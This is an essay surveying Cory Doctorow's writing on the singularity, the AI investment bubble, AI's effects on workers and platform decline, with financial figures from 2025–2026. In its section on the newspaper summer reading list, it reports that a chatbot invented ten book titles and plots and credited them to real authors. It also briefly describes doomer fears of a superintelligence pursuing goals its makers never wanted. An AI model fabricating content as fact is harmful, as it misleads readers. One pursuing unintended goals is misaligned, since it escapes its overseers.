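# Cory Doctorow on AI hype, the AI bubble and warnings of AI doom

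## Doctorow's work and his early writing on the singularity

Cory Doctorow is a Canadian science-fiction writer, blogger and campaigner for digital rights. He published his first novel, *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, in 2003 and put the full text online for free at the same time. *Little Brother* (2008), a thriller about teenagers and state surveillance, became a bestseller. His activism goes back as far as his fiction. In *Cory Doctorow on Walkaway*, Danaylov (2019) lists Doctorow's software start-up, OpenCola, his co-editorship of the group blog Boing Boing, and his long association with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a non-profit that defends civil liberties in technology law and once employed him as its director of European affairs. Since 2020 his main outlet has been his own blog, Pluralistic. He also coined "enshittification" to describe how a platform first serves its users,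 then its business customers, and finally only itself.

In late 2026, Doctorow's position is roughly that large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, have real but modest uses. LLMs learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. He thinks investors have created a bubble around them, that salesmen persuade employers to replace workers with software that cannot do the work, and that warnings of AI ending humanity help the industry raise money. In an August 2026 interview with the Australian broadcaster ABC, which also ran as ChinaTechNews' *Cory Doctorow thinks tech executives' story about AI is not an inevitability* (2026), he called it "just impossible" that a "word-guessing program" becomes superintelligent once people have taught it enough words.

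Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that the future becomes unpredictable. The usual reasoning is that a machine good enough at engineering could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its standard form. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence imminent, and the blog post *Is the singularity near?* (2006) quotes him as predicting it within thirty years. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who consider superintelligence an existential risk fear a system that outthinks its makers and pursues something they never wanted. Doctorow, like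 others, calls these people "doomers", usually disparagingly.

In the 2000s, though, Doctorow's writing on the singularity was mostly about uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer. He said very little in those pieces about murderous AI.

### Questions for Ray Kurzweil

In June 2005 *Asimov's Science Fiction* published Doctorow's interview with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who did most to popularise the singularity. Doctorow reprinted it in his essay collection *Content* (2008) as "When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device". In the interview, Kurzweil argues that computing power is getting exponentially cheaper and brain scanning finer, so that it will one day be possible to measure a brain in full and run the copy on a machine that matches it. Doctorow liked Kurzweil. He compared him to a Robert Heinlein hero and wrote that he had argued "persuasively"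 in 1990 that machine intelligence was near. He also raised objections, which are stronger than his friendly tone suggests.

Doctorow began with a question about identity. The characters in *Down and Out* keep backups of themselves, and he wanted to know whether someone restored from a backup is the same person. One answer adapts Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which a computer passes if a judge who chats with it takes it for a human. In the adapted version, a copy that answers questions as you would is you. But Doctorow in 2005 could write things he could not have written seventeen years earlier, when he sent *Asimov's* his first story, and he asked whether his earlier self was therefore a different person. Kurzweil conceded that his own self of ten years before would fail a Ray Kurzweil Turing Test. He replied that people accept this kind of change all the time, since the particles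 in their neurons turn over within days while the pattern shifts only gradually.

Doctorow and Kurzweil disagreed more sharply about how anyone would get a working mind out of a brain scan. There are endless ways to model a brain in software, and few or none of them would be conscious. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil had relied on evolutionary algorithms to find the right one. These generate thousands or millions of random programs, test each on a task such as sorting a list of numbers, delete all but the best, mutate the survivors and repeat. Doctorow pointed out that this requires a way to score each candidate, and asked how a machine would grade a trillion brains on which is most like a conscious mind, or most like the particular person scanned. "But it's a cheat," he wrote, and Kurzweil admitted to "a sleight of hand". Kurzweil said his newer book relied on understanding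 the brain instead. He said researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen of its several hundred regions, and he was confident of reverse-engineering the rest in about twenty years.

Those twenty years are up, and nobody has a working model of a human brain. LLM developers instead made machines fluent by scoring them on how well they predict the next piece of a text, a score any computer can calculate. Doctorow had found a real gap in the plan for copying minds, but it turned out not to matter much for building machines that don't copy any particular person.

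Doctorow then told Kurzweil that what people *can* do with a technology matters less than what they will be *allowed* to do with it. His example was file-sharing, a general-purpose tool with good and bad uses. Universities were monitoring their networks and punishing students for writing legitimate software, he said, and grandmothers were losing their savings over it. He asked what would happen when the new tool was "transcendent super-intelligence", and whether the authorities would be justified in "razing the whole ecosystem to eliminate a few parasites". In 2005, then, the danger Doctorow associated with superintelligence was the crackdown. Kurzweil agreed, arguing that regulation drives technology underground. He named designer viruses as the most daunting weapon of mass destruction and proposed a $100 billion programme of biological defences instead of controls. Doctorow did not challenge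 any of this.

Doctorow opened by asking whether the singularity is "a technical belief system or a spiritual one". He thought it resembled a faith in which people who live cleanly and hold out long enough shed their flesh and leave only the soul, unless unbelievers get in the way first. He ended without settling the question, guessing that it might be both.

### The Stanford talk of 2006

Eleven months later Doctorow was on a stage with Kurzweil at the first Singularity Summit, held at Stanford on 13 May 2006. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded the conference that year with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* quotes a count of more than 1,800 filled seats, with another 1,000 people on the waiting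 list. The philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risks, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's research fellow and later the best-known AI doomer, spoke on the "intelligence explosion".

Doctorow's talk at the Singularity Summit was about copyright law as a threat to technology, not about dangerous AI. He announced its title in Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit at Stanford this Saturday* as "Singularity or Dark Age? How the copyright wars threaten technological progress".

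The Singularity Institute put a video of the talk online, and *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* indexes it. There is little written record of the talk beyond the announcement. *Is the singularity near?*, written by a blogger who attended, singles out Kurzweil, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the roboticist Sebastian Thrun. *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006), another attendee's photo post, shows Doctorow photographing the audience from the stage and reports that he recommended "continuous partial attention", but it doesn't explain his argument. The file-sharing passage in the Kurzweil interview is probably the nearest written guide to what he meant by a dark age.

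The organisers gave each speaker a question. Doctorow's was "Will our technology serve us, or control us?", according to the press release that Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. This question matters more for what came later than the other surviving details.

He spent the following years working out an answer, and by the end of 2011 he saw copyright as a special case of a broader problem. At a hacker congress in Germany, Doctorow told the audience that he was sick of giving copyright talks and wanted to discuss general-purpose computers. In the talk's abstract, which Danaylov reproduces, he pointed out that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones a government or a record company dislikes. A law that demands such a machine therefore results in an ordinary computer with spyware on it, running programs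 that its owner can neither inspect nor stop. Doctorow granted that computers could do serious harm, mentioning gun parts from 3D printers and mid-air collisions, but he objected to the remedy. According to a summary of a follow-up talk at Google, also on Danaylov's site, he used HAL, the computer in *2001* that refuses an astronaut's order, to ask who gets to decide whether the user can override the computer or the computer can override the user.

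### The progressive apocalypse

Doctorow was still fond of singularity enthusiasts in 2007. That May, in Boing Boing (2007), he recommended the summit videos, praised the "killer speakers" and called Hofstadter his hero. He also repeated a nickname for the singularity, "The Rapture of the Nerds", which he credited to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod. Two months later he based a column for the science-fiction magazine *Locus* on that joke. *Content* also reprints this column, under its original title, "The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights".

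Doctorow began the column by arguing that novelists who write about the future are really writing about their own time. His examples were Orwell, who turned 1948 into *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and Isaac Asimov, whose *Foundation* is the New Deal in space. Futurists do the same with a commercial motive, he argued. Consultants, columnists and venture capitalists describe a future full of "whatever it is they want to sell us or warn us away from". The words "warn us away from" are relevant to what he later said about AI companies and their warnings.

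Doctorow drew on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's *Stumbling on Happiness* (2006) to explain how people imagine the future. According to Gilbert, people remember the past in fragments and fill the gaps with the present, so someone enjoying lunch will report that breakfast was delicious. They picture the future in the same way. Doctorow thought this habit produces two grand stories. In the "lapsarian" story, the world declines from a lost paradise, as childhood gives way to aching joints, and a decline that never stops has to end in an apocalypse. In the progressive story, each generation improves on the last, but people eventually run out of improvements to imagine, so this story also needs an end point, which is the singularity. After it, minds live as software, run as fast as they like and exist in multiple copies, and humanity is over, "in rapture and joy". Doctorow concluded that both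 stories are illusions and that people can check a prediction against reality only in the present.

Doctorow's argument explains well why the singularity appeals to people, and he was still calling the singularity a progressive apocalypse when Danaylov interviewed him in 2012. It is weaker as a case against the singularity. Gilbert's central finding, as Doctorow describes it, is that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy, which doesn't show how well engineers predict the price of computing. A forecast can also satisfy a religious craving and still come true. Vinge would have accepted much of Doctorow's conclusion, since his singularity is itself a claim that prediction fails beyond a certain point.

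The column does not describe a singularity in which the machines kill everyone, though Doctorow had appeared on the same programme as Bostrom and Yudkowsky the year before. He already had two ideas he could have used to describe one, a secular end of the world and a theory of why people find such endings attractive. He makes the comparison with religion again in his recent posts and now applies it to the doomers as well.

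### The Rapture of the Nerds

MacLeod's phrase became the title of a comic novel that Doctorow and the British author Charles Stross published in 2012. *The Rapture of the Nerds* grew out of two novellas from the early 2000s, "Jury Service" and "Appeals Court", to which they added a third part. The story is set late in the twenty-first century, after the enthusiasts have uploaded themselves to live as software in a cloud of machinery around the sun. About a billion people remain on Earth. The uploaded minds pester them with designs for new technologies, many of them ruinous, so Earth drafts random citizens onto juries that decide which inventions to allow. Huw, a Welsh technophobe who mostly wants to be left alone, is summoned to serve on a jury and by the last part has also become an uploaded mind.

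Much of the novel's humor mocks transcendence, with minds that have escaped the body and outgrown human intelligence behaving like people who send junk mail. The people who refused to go come off little better. Doctorow, who was co-editing a blog full of gadgets at the time, did not share Huw's disgust with technology. He also did not offer this kind of story as a forecast. In 2005 he said that the singularity fiction he had written, usually with Stross, had the same relation to futurism "as romance novels do to love". Stross seems to have been at least as wary of grand schemes, judging by the title of his interview with Danaylov, "The World is Complicated. Elegant Narratives Explaining Everything Are Wrong!" The jury is the part of the plot closest to Doctorow's essays, because its job is to ask what an invention will do to the people who have to live with it.

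### After ChatGPT

That question has since become his rule for judging any machine. In 2026, twenty years after the Stanford organisers gave him a very similar question, he told the ABC that the point of good science fiction is to ask "who the gadgets do things for and who the gadgets do things to". His example was Robert Moses, the New York planner who, in a famous story, built the overpasses on a beach road too low for buses to keep Black people away from the beach. (Historians dispute Moses's motive.) Doctorow said that the overpass itself isn't racist and that a lower bus would undo its politics.

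In 2005 and 2011 Doctorow was defending a general-purpose technology from record companies and regulators who wanted to cripple it. Now the technology is the LLM, and his opponents are the companies that sell it and the employers who buy it. His example in the ABC interview is a spell-checker, which a writer can use to do better work and a boss can use as an excuse to fire the sub-editor. Both times he objected to somebody else deciding what a person's tools would do, so his position has changed less than the change of opponents suggests. In 2019 he told Danaylov, "Multiplicity is better than a singularity," and that remark still fits his position.

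Doctorow once found Kurzweil persuasive, but he now says that superintelligence from LLMs is impossible, and he titled a September 2026 piece "LLMs are real, AI is fake". In the ABC interview, he argued that statistical analysis and understanding can produce the same output without being the same thing. He said that if you tell your spouse you want a divorce, your spouse will have some idea where the thought came from, whereas a chatbot will have none.

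The example is odd because a chatbot with ten years of the couple's messages could offer a decent guess, while a human stranger without them could not. If good guesses count as evidence of understanding, the chatbot may pass; otherwise, no example of this kind can show that it fails, and Doctorow needs some other reason to say so. "Too many words" is also a dated description of how companies make these systems, since developers now train them further by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems.

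Doctorow's rule about gadgets is to ask whom a machine serves, which assumes that it serves somebody. Yudkowsky fears a machine that serves nobody, neither the boss nor the worker. The only thing in Doctorow's account that rules out such a machine is his confidence that no one can build it out of an LLM.

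## Why he calls AI a financial bubble

Doctorow's explanation of the AI boom starts with monopoly, and much of it would apply to any fashionable technology. He gave his fullest account in a December 2025 lecture, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, which condensed the book he published in June 2026.

### Growth stocks

Google handles about 90% of web searches, so it can't grow much by winning more of them. Doctorow argues that this is a crisis for a company like Google because of how investors price its shares. A share is a claim on future profits, and people pay more for a claim on profits they expect to rise. The usual measure is the price-to-earnings ratio, a company's market value divided by its yearly profit. Doctorow gave Amazon's ratio as 36 and that of the retailer Target, a "mature" company, as 10. (He spoke of each dollar a company "brings in", which sounds like sales,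 but the ratio is about profit.)

Suppose a company makes $10 billion a year in profit and investors value it at 40 times earnings, or $400 billion. If they then decide it has stopped growing and value it at only 15 times earnings, or $150 billion, it loses $250 billion of market value with its profit unchanged. Expectations don't have to move far for this to happen. In the simplest textbook model, a company that pays out all its profit is worth next year's profit divided by (r − g), where r is the yearly return investors demand and g is the rate at which they expect profit to grow forever. If r is 9%, the company is worth 40 times next year's profit when g is 6.5%, and 15 times when g is about 2.3%.

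Doctorow gives the real example of Facebook, which lost $240 billion of market value in a day in early 2022 after telling investors that its American growth was slightly slower than expected. In *Cory Doctorow Predicts the AI Bubble Will Burst*, Kilian (2026) recounts that Doctorow's book adds the example of the chip maker Nvidia, which lost $600 billion in one day in 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap chatbot.

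Executives dread such a fall partly because highly priced shares work like money. Amazon can offer a star engineer or a start-up's owners new shares, which it creates by "typing zeroes into a spreadsheet", while Target has to pay in dollars. Once the share price drops, employees who took their pay in stock leave, and the company needs cash to replace them. So a company that already dominates its market needs a new one to talk about. In *Cory Doctorow*, an interview published by McGuirk (2026), Doctorow said the new market is so often imaginary because rivals can dispute a plan to take over an existing market but not a plan to dominate one that doesn't exist yet. His examples are cryptocurrency, the metaverse and AI.

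Doctorow's account of the finance is mostly standard, but he makes new shares sound cheaper than they are. Each one reduces existing owners' stake in the company, so paying in shares is a bargain only when the market has overpriced them. Nvidia and Facebook's parent, Meta, also recovered from their crashes. More importantly, a company with nowhere to grow has the same motive to promote a good technology as a bad one. Amazon's move from retail into cloud computing was a growth story too, and it came true. The argument gives a reason to distrust what executives say about AI, but it can't show whether customers will eventually pay enough to justify the spending.

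The book's example of a company using AI to change its image is General Motors, which owned the self-driving car start-up Cruise. Remote staff had to help steer Cruise's supposedly autonomous cars. The book review *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety* quotes the passage, in which GM gambles that investors will stop seeing "a tired old 'mature' car company" and start seeing a technology company. A higher price-to-earnings ratio might then let GM hire enough engineers and buy enough start-ups to become one in fact. If the plan failed, insiders could still sell their shares while the price was high. GM gave up on Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on them. Spending that much suggests that GM's managers partly believed it could become a technology company. Doctorow accepts that technology bosses intend to win their bets, but says their primary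 goal is to keep the market convinced until the next bubble.

### Who believes the story

AI's promoters say it will replace workers. In Doctorow's version of their sales pitch, a hospital fires nine-tenths of its radiologists, saves $20 million a year, pays $10 million of that to the AI vendor and keeps the rest. Similar deals across the economy add up to the $13 trillion growth story that he attributes to the bank Morgan Stanley. Doctorow says the software can't do the work, but his financial argument depends only on employers buying it.

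Doctorow argues that the bubble doesn't depend on investors believing in AI. In *AI solipsists and AI cynics*, posted in July 2026, he divided AI's backers into two groups. The solipsists are billionaires who, he thinks, don't see other people as fully real, so they can easily imagine a company without workers. The cynics don't believe in AI but expect others to. He borrowed John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investing to a beauty contest in which you win by guessing which contestant the other judges will pick. A cynic cares only whether a salesman can convince bosses that AI can do their workers' jobs, and plans to sell the shares before the bosses find out that it can't. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), Doctorow expected the losers to be ordinary savers, whose index funds automatically buy newly listed companies.

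Every boom has some cynics, but Doctorow offers no evidence of how many this one has, and his account of what billionaires think is speculation. Because his theory includes both cynics and believers, it is also hard to think of an investor whose behaviour would contradict it. The managers of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, look more like believers. By the end of 2025 they had promised cloud providers an estimated $665 billion for computing power, in contracts running to 2030, according to 龙 (2026), in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. OpenAI owes the money whether or not demand grows as expected, and it would be odd for its managers to agree to that if they expected to leave before the crash.

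### Seven companies and a "$100b IOU"

Doctorow uses two figures for the size of the bubble. The first, from his 2026 book, is that seven companies make up 35% of the US stock market, as measured by the S&P 500 index of large companies. Jain (2026), in *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI*, lists them as Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Tesla and Amazon. The second is $1.4 trillion. In June 2026 he told Salon that the bubble had doubled from $700 billion since he wrote the book. In July he wrote that AI's boosters had *spent* over $1.4 trillion, most of it in the past year, but in the interview that McGuirk published the same month, the money was only "committed". That interview links the number to an October 2025 Reuters report about the plans of one company, OpenAI. The "spent" version is doubtful because money promised over many years has not all been spent yet.

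The 35% figure needs similar care. In September 2025 a Cornell student asked Doctorow whether a third of the stock market was tied up in seven AI companies with no way to become profitable. By his own account, he answered, "Yes, that's right." That was wrong, because most of the seven make large profits from advertising, phones, cloud computing or chips, and the big loss-maker, OpenAI, is not among them. A blogger made this point in a reply, *The "dogshit economics" of AI according to Cory Doctorow*, agreeing that AI is a bubble but arguing that diversified giants would survive its collapse. Google took in about $128 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a headline in Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026).

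But a company can stay solvent and still lose most of its market value. In his book, Doctorow writes of "amputating" 35% of the market, which would require all seven companies to become worthless. If their share prices instead fell from 40 times earnings to 15, as in the illustration above, the index would directly lose about 22%, a serious crash that could spread.

In the December 2025 lecture, Doctorow said that the seven companies "endlessly pass around the same $100b IOU". He had explained how this works in September, in *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*. Microsoft "invests" in OpenAI by giving it $10 billion of credit for Microsoft's servers. OpenAI reports this as an investment, and when it uses the credit, Microsoft records $10 billion of revenue. Nvidia likewise puts money into data-centre companies that spend it on Nvidia's chips. This circular financing lets a supplier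 report sales without receiving money from an outside customer. The chips and servers are real, but if demand falls short, the supplier loses both a customer and an investment.

Some of Doctorow's supporting details are wrong. In the same post, he wrote that "tens of thousands" of AI chips normally burn out during one 54-day training run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes what appears to be the same run, in which Meta used about 16,000 chips and had a few hundred hardware failures.

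### Whether AI companies can make money

Doctorow's central claim in September 2025 was that the companies that build AI models "can't be profitable." He based this on their unit economics, meaning what a business gains or loses on each additional customer. Amazon and the early web companies also lost money, he wrote, but their costs fell with each generation of technology and each new customer improved their finances. Following the newsletter writer Ed Zitron, he argued that each generation of AI costs far more than the last and each new customer adds to the losses.

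The companies' accounts now make it possible to check this. OpenAI lost $21 billion on its operations in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and about $38.5 billion in total, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). But these losses don't come from serving customers. According to 龙, OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and spent $3.5 billion delivering its services, which mostly means running the models. Its gross margin was therefore 39%, up from 33% a year earlier. It also spent $8.6 billion on research, including the training of new models.

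By Caijing's figures, revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was about 12 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, while computing and infrastructure costs were just under 5 times as high. If each new customer made the losses worse, costs should have grown faster than revenue.

The blogger who replied to Doctorow had reached a similar conclusion from outside the AI companies. Independent hosting firms rent out models published by other companies and have no motive to subsidise them, yet their prices are competitive with the developers' own. DeepSeek said its standard prices left a margin of about 80% over the cost of its chips. The blogger also quotes estimates of 80% to 95% for the leading American models. Those look too high beside OpenAI's 39%, but the blogger's conclusion still holds.

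The latest quarterly figures come from Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*:

| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on previous quarter | almost 50% | about 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of $2.5 billion |
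| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Anthropic's adjusted profit also leaves out stock-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations to charity. With those costs included, it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because it had to buy expensive computing power at short notice.

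One leading AI company has already had a profitable quarter before interest, tax and financial charges, which is hard to reconcile with "can't". OpenAI fits Doctorow's picture better, though its margin improved from −150% to −109% in one quarter while its dollar loss grew.

Doctorow could reply that AI companies have to keep doing research, because one that stopped training new models would save billions but then lose its customers to a better or cheaper rival. Competition has already led to price cuts and discounts that took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. The contracts the companies have signed are more worrying, and they support a stronger argument than the one he made. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, or roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. OpenAI's $665 billion of contracts run only to 2030. Neither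 company can meet these bills without growing, so if growth stalls, either could go under even if it makes money on every customer.

Doctorow was right to be wary of "annualised revenue", which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, but four times its actual revenue for the quarter is $40 billion. Rapid growth within the quarter could explain that gap. It is harder to excuse that the $50 billion figure, which came out in October, was $20 billion below what OpenAI had told investors a month earlier, as Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

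### What a crash would leave behind

Doctorow called AI a bubble well before these sums got so large. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, a column for *Locus* in December 2023, he assumed AI was a bubble and asked what would remain after it burst. The dot-com crash of 2000 left behind cheap servers and office chairs, and a generation of dropouts whom investors had paid to learn programming. The telecoms company WorldCom was a fraud, but its fibre-optic cable stayed in the ground, and Doctorow now gets his home internet through some of it. He thought cryptocurrency would leave little beyond "bad digital art and worse Austrian economics" and a few programmers who knew the language Rust.

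He suspected that the largest AI models would not survive. Even if someone bought a bankrupt company's model for almost nothing, the electricity for each query would still make it very expensive to run. He also could not think of a use that was both low-stakes and lucrative. People who can tolerate errors, such as children cheating on homework, don't pay much. Hospitals and carmakers pay well but can't tolerate errors, so they need a human to check everything, which eliminates the savings.

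Programming turned out to be close to one. Companies pay a great deal for it, and they can often test a program before anyone relies on it. Landymore credits coding tools for Anthropic's hold on corporate customers. By the end of September 2026 more than 11,900 customers were each bringing Anthropic over $100,000 a year. Doctorow sorted uses by how much an error costs and left out how cheaply someone can catch it. (He disputes that these errors are easy to catch, which is part of his case about workers.)

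In 2023 he expected small models that run on ordinary computers to survive the crash, but worried that they would then stop improving, because developers derived them from large models. By 2025 he was more hopeful. He advised Cornell to plan for a world with chips at "ten cents on the dollar", plenty of statisticians looking for work, and open models with "vast potential for improvement". He expects people to run these models on their own laptops and phones to transcribe recordings, summarise documents and clean up photos.

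Doctorow's point about open models has held up well. The programmer Simon Willison titled a post of 3 November 2026 "Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too", a much harder task than transcription. Larger open models don't fit on a laptop, but hosting firms rent them out cheaply. The blogger who answered Doctorow put the cost of using one for a coding session of several days at about $8.

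Cheap chips are less convincing as a lasting benefit of the bubble. Fibre laid in the 1990s still works, whereas Doctorow himself says that chips lose value faster than almost anything except fresh fish. The survival of open models is also hard to reconcile with his warning that after the crash companies will go "from dysfunctional AI systems to nothing", since a company that had replaced its staff with AI could move to an open model on rented machines. But a crash could cut off the money for training better models, as he worried in 2023. DeepSeek, often cited as the frugal alternative, had spent about $1.6 billion on chips, by one estimate the blogger quotes.

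### Since September 2025

Doctorow called the bubble's collapse "nigh" in September 2025 and "imminent" in July 2026, but as of early December 2026 it hasn't happened. His September 2025 post cited an estimate that the whole AI industry was making $45 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in $27 billion a quarter, or about $108 billion a year at that rate. That is still far below the $2 trillion a year that the industry would need by 2030, according to the consultancy Bain, which the post also cited.

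Investors haven't lost interest either. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 against an offer price of $83, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at just over $97 on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). At that price the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, or nearly 180 times its annualised adjusted operating profit for the third quarter. Amazon's ratio in Doctorow's lecture was 36. Anthropic is growing far faster than Amazon, but that valuation leaves it badly exposed to the kind of fall he describes.

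Doctorow has never said when the bubble will burst, and the maxim he likes to quote, the economist Herbert Stein's "Anything that can't go on forever eventually stops", doesn't include a date. His claim about profits is easier to test. If OpenAI and Anthropic use revenue from customers to pay for training and their computing contracts over the next few years, he was wrong, even if their shares crash along the way. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value after the dot-com peak, and Doctorow counts Amazon among the sound businesses. For him to be right about AI, the crash would have to make companies shut down most of their large models because the income no longer covers the cost of running them, as he predicted in 2025.

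## What he says AI does to workers and customers

### Centaurs and reverse centaurs

Some people who use AI at work say it has ruined their jobs, and others in similar jobs say they love it. Doctorow thinks both groups are right. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (2025), he explains the difference with two terms from automation theory. A centaur is a person assisted by a machine that the person directs, like a human head on a horse's body. A reverse centaur is a person made to serve a machine and work at its pace.

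Doctorow describes working as a centaur himself when he wanted to quote something from a podcast but couldn't remember where he had heard it. He ran 30 hours of audio through Whisper, an open transcription model from OpenAI, on his laptop. An hour or two later he had transcripts to search. He found the quote and played the recording to check it. Nobody had told him to use Whisper, and he could have stopped using it if the transcripts had been bad.

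His usual example of a reverse centaur is an Amazon delivery driver. In the speech reprinted in *The Reverse-Centaur's Guide to AI* (2026), he describes cameras in the cabin that take points off when the driver looks the wrong way, and that watch the driver's mouth because Amazon forbids singing. Jain, citing Doctorow's book, adds that drivers have to run nine apps, which score their braking and swerving, and that Amazon classes them as contractors to avoid paying them a minimum wage. Doctorow says Amazon needs a driver only because the van can't drive itself or carry a parcel to the door.

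Doctorow also argues that the effects of automation depend on who controls it. In Democracy Now!'s *How to Think About AI*, he said that workers who control automation usually use it to make a better product, while owners use it to make more of the product. Because the machine loses value every year, its owner wants to run it as fast as possible, and the people working beside it have to keep up. His evidence is that Amazon's highly automated warehouses have three times the injuries of others. Gizmodo's *AI Won’t Replace Jobs, but Tech Bros Want You to Be Afraid* reports a lower figure from 2022 federal data, more than twice the rate of serious injuries. Doctorow says the automation causes the injuries, but a comparison between companies can't establish that, because Amazon differs from its rivals in other ways too.

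I think the distinction explains a lot of the conflicting testimony, but it doesn't show whether a tool works. People who choose their own tools abandon the ones that disappoint them, so the satisfied users are partly those whose tasks happened to suit AI. Solove (2026), in *Cory Doctorow’s The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI*, quotes the book as saying "you can bet" that people who call a tool worse than useless had it imposed on them. Doctorow would be wrong fairly often, because plenty of people have freely tried a chatbot and found it useless.

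### The summer reading list

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* distributed "Heat Index", a 64-page summer supplement that recommended 15 books. The first real book on the list was the eleventh, Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse*, according to Axios' *Chicago paper's "reading list" full of fake, likely AI-generated titles* (2025). A chatbot had invented the titles and plots of the first ten and credited them to real authors such as Andy Weir and Min Jin Lee. Marco Buscaglia, the freelance writer who compiled the list, hadn't checked them.

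Doctorow was more interested in how much work Buscaglia had. Jason Koebler, a journalist at the technology site 404 Media, had noticed that Buscaglia wrote nearly the whole supplement. When Koebler compiled similar lists as an intern, he worked in a team of three, with an experienced journalist in charge and a fact-checking department to support them. Doctorow concluded that Buscaglia was doing the work of dozens of people, which nobody could do without AI, and that his real job was to be the AI's "accountability sink". Doctorow borrows the phrase from the writer Dan Davies and uses it for someone whom a company pays to take the blame.

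Buscaglia took the blame, calling himself "completely at fault". *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025) reports that the syndicator King Features, a unit of the magazine company Hearst, fired him for using AI without disclosing it. But nobody else had checked the list either. An executive at the *Sun-Times*'s owner admitted in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that no one there had reviewed the supplement, because they assumed King Features had edited it. It was unclear who at King Features should have done so. Buscaglia had assembled the package in February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), so the companies had about three months to check the 15 books on the list.

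The case is good evidence about blame but weaker evidence about reverse centaurs. Doctorow concedes he doesn't know whether anyone told Buscaglia to use AI, and King Features had a policy against it. If Buscaglia chose the chatbot himself and hid it, by Doctorow's definition he was a centaur who made a bad choice, though a low enough fee could have left him little choice. The two terms don't clearly describe a freelancer who controls his methods but not his workload.

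### The human who checks

On Democracy Now! in June 2026, Doctorow described two ways to sell the same software to a hospital with ten radiologists, who together cost $3 million a year and each read 100 X-rays a day. A vendor could charge the hospital $1 million a year for a program that prompts a radiologist, a couple of times a day, to take another look at an X-ray. Doctorow would welcome that. But he says vendors actually pitch a plan in which the hospital fires nine of the ten and has the tenth approve the program's reports. When the program misses a tumour and a patient dies, he says, the hospital blames the tenth radiologist.

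He describes this person as clicking OK a hundred times a minute. By his own figures, the rate would be 1,000 X-rays a day, or about two a minute over an eight-hour shift, which is still far too fast.

More time might not solve the problem. In a 2023 passage that Willison reproduces, Doctorow argued that someone who supervises a machine that is nearly always right becomes unable to spot its errors, and the job becomes "just press the green button". Researchers who study pilots call this automation complacency. In his December 2025 lecture, he added that an LLM's mistakes are unusually hard to see because it picks probable words, so its errors look probable too.

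His claim that the checker is there *in order to* absorb liability goes further. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already used the term "moral crumple zone" for operators who take the blame for automated systems they barely control. But a hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence too, so it can shift the disgrace to a radiologist more easily than the damages. Doctorow also grants that radiologists are scarce and can currently dictate how hospitals use AI. Klenske (2025) wrote in *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI* that their 2025 annual meeting was "again full of humans", after years of predictions that AI would replace them. So the radiologist story is a warning about what hospitals might do if radiologists lost that bargaining power.

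### Enshittification

Customers suffer too, and Doctorow's theory about them is older than the AI boom. Enshittification has three stages, and his standard example is Facebook:

1. The platform treats its users well. Facebook promised not to spy on people, and they joined, until leaving meant losing touch with their friends.
2. The platform takes from its users to please its business customers. Facebook gave advertisers personal data and gave publishers free readers, until both depended on it.
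3. The platform takes from everyone. Advertisers pay more for less, publishers pay to reach their own followers, and users see little of what they came for.

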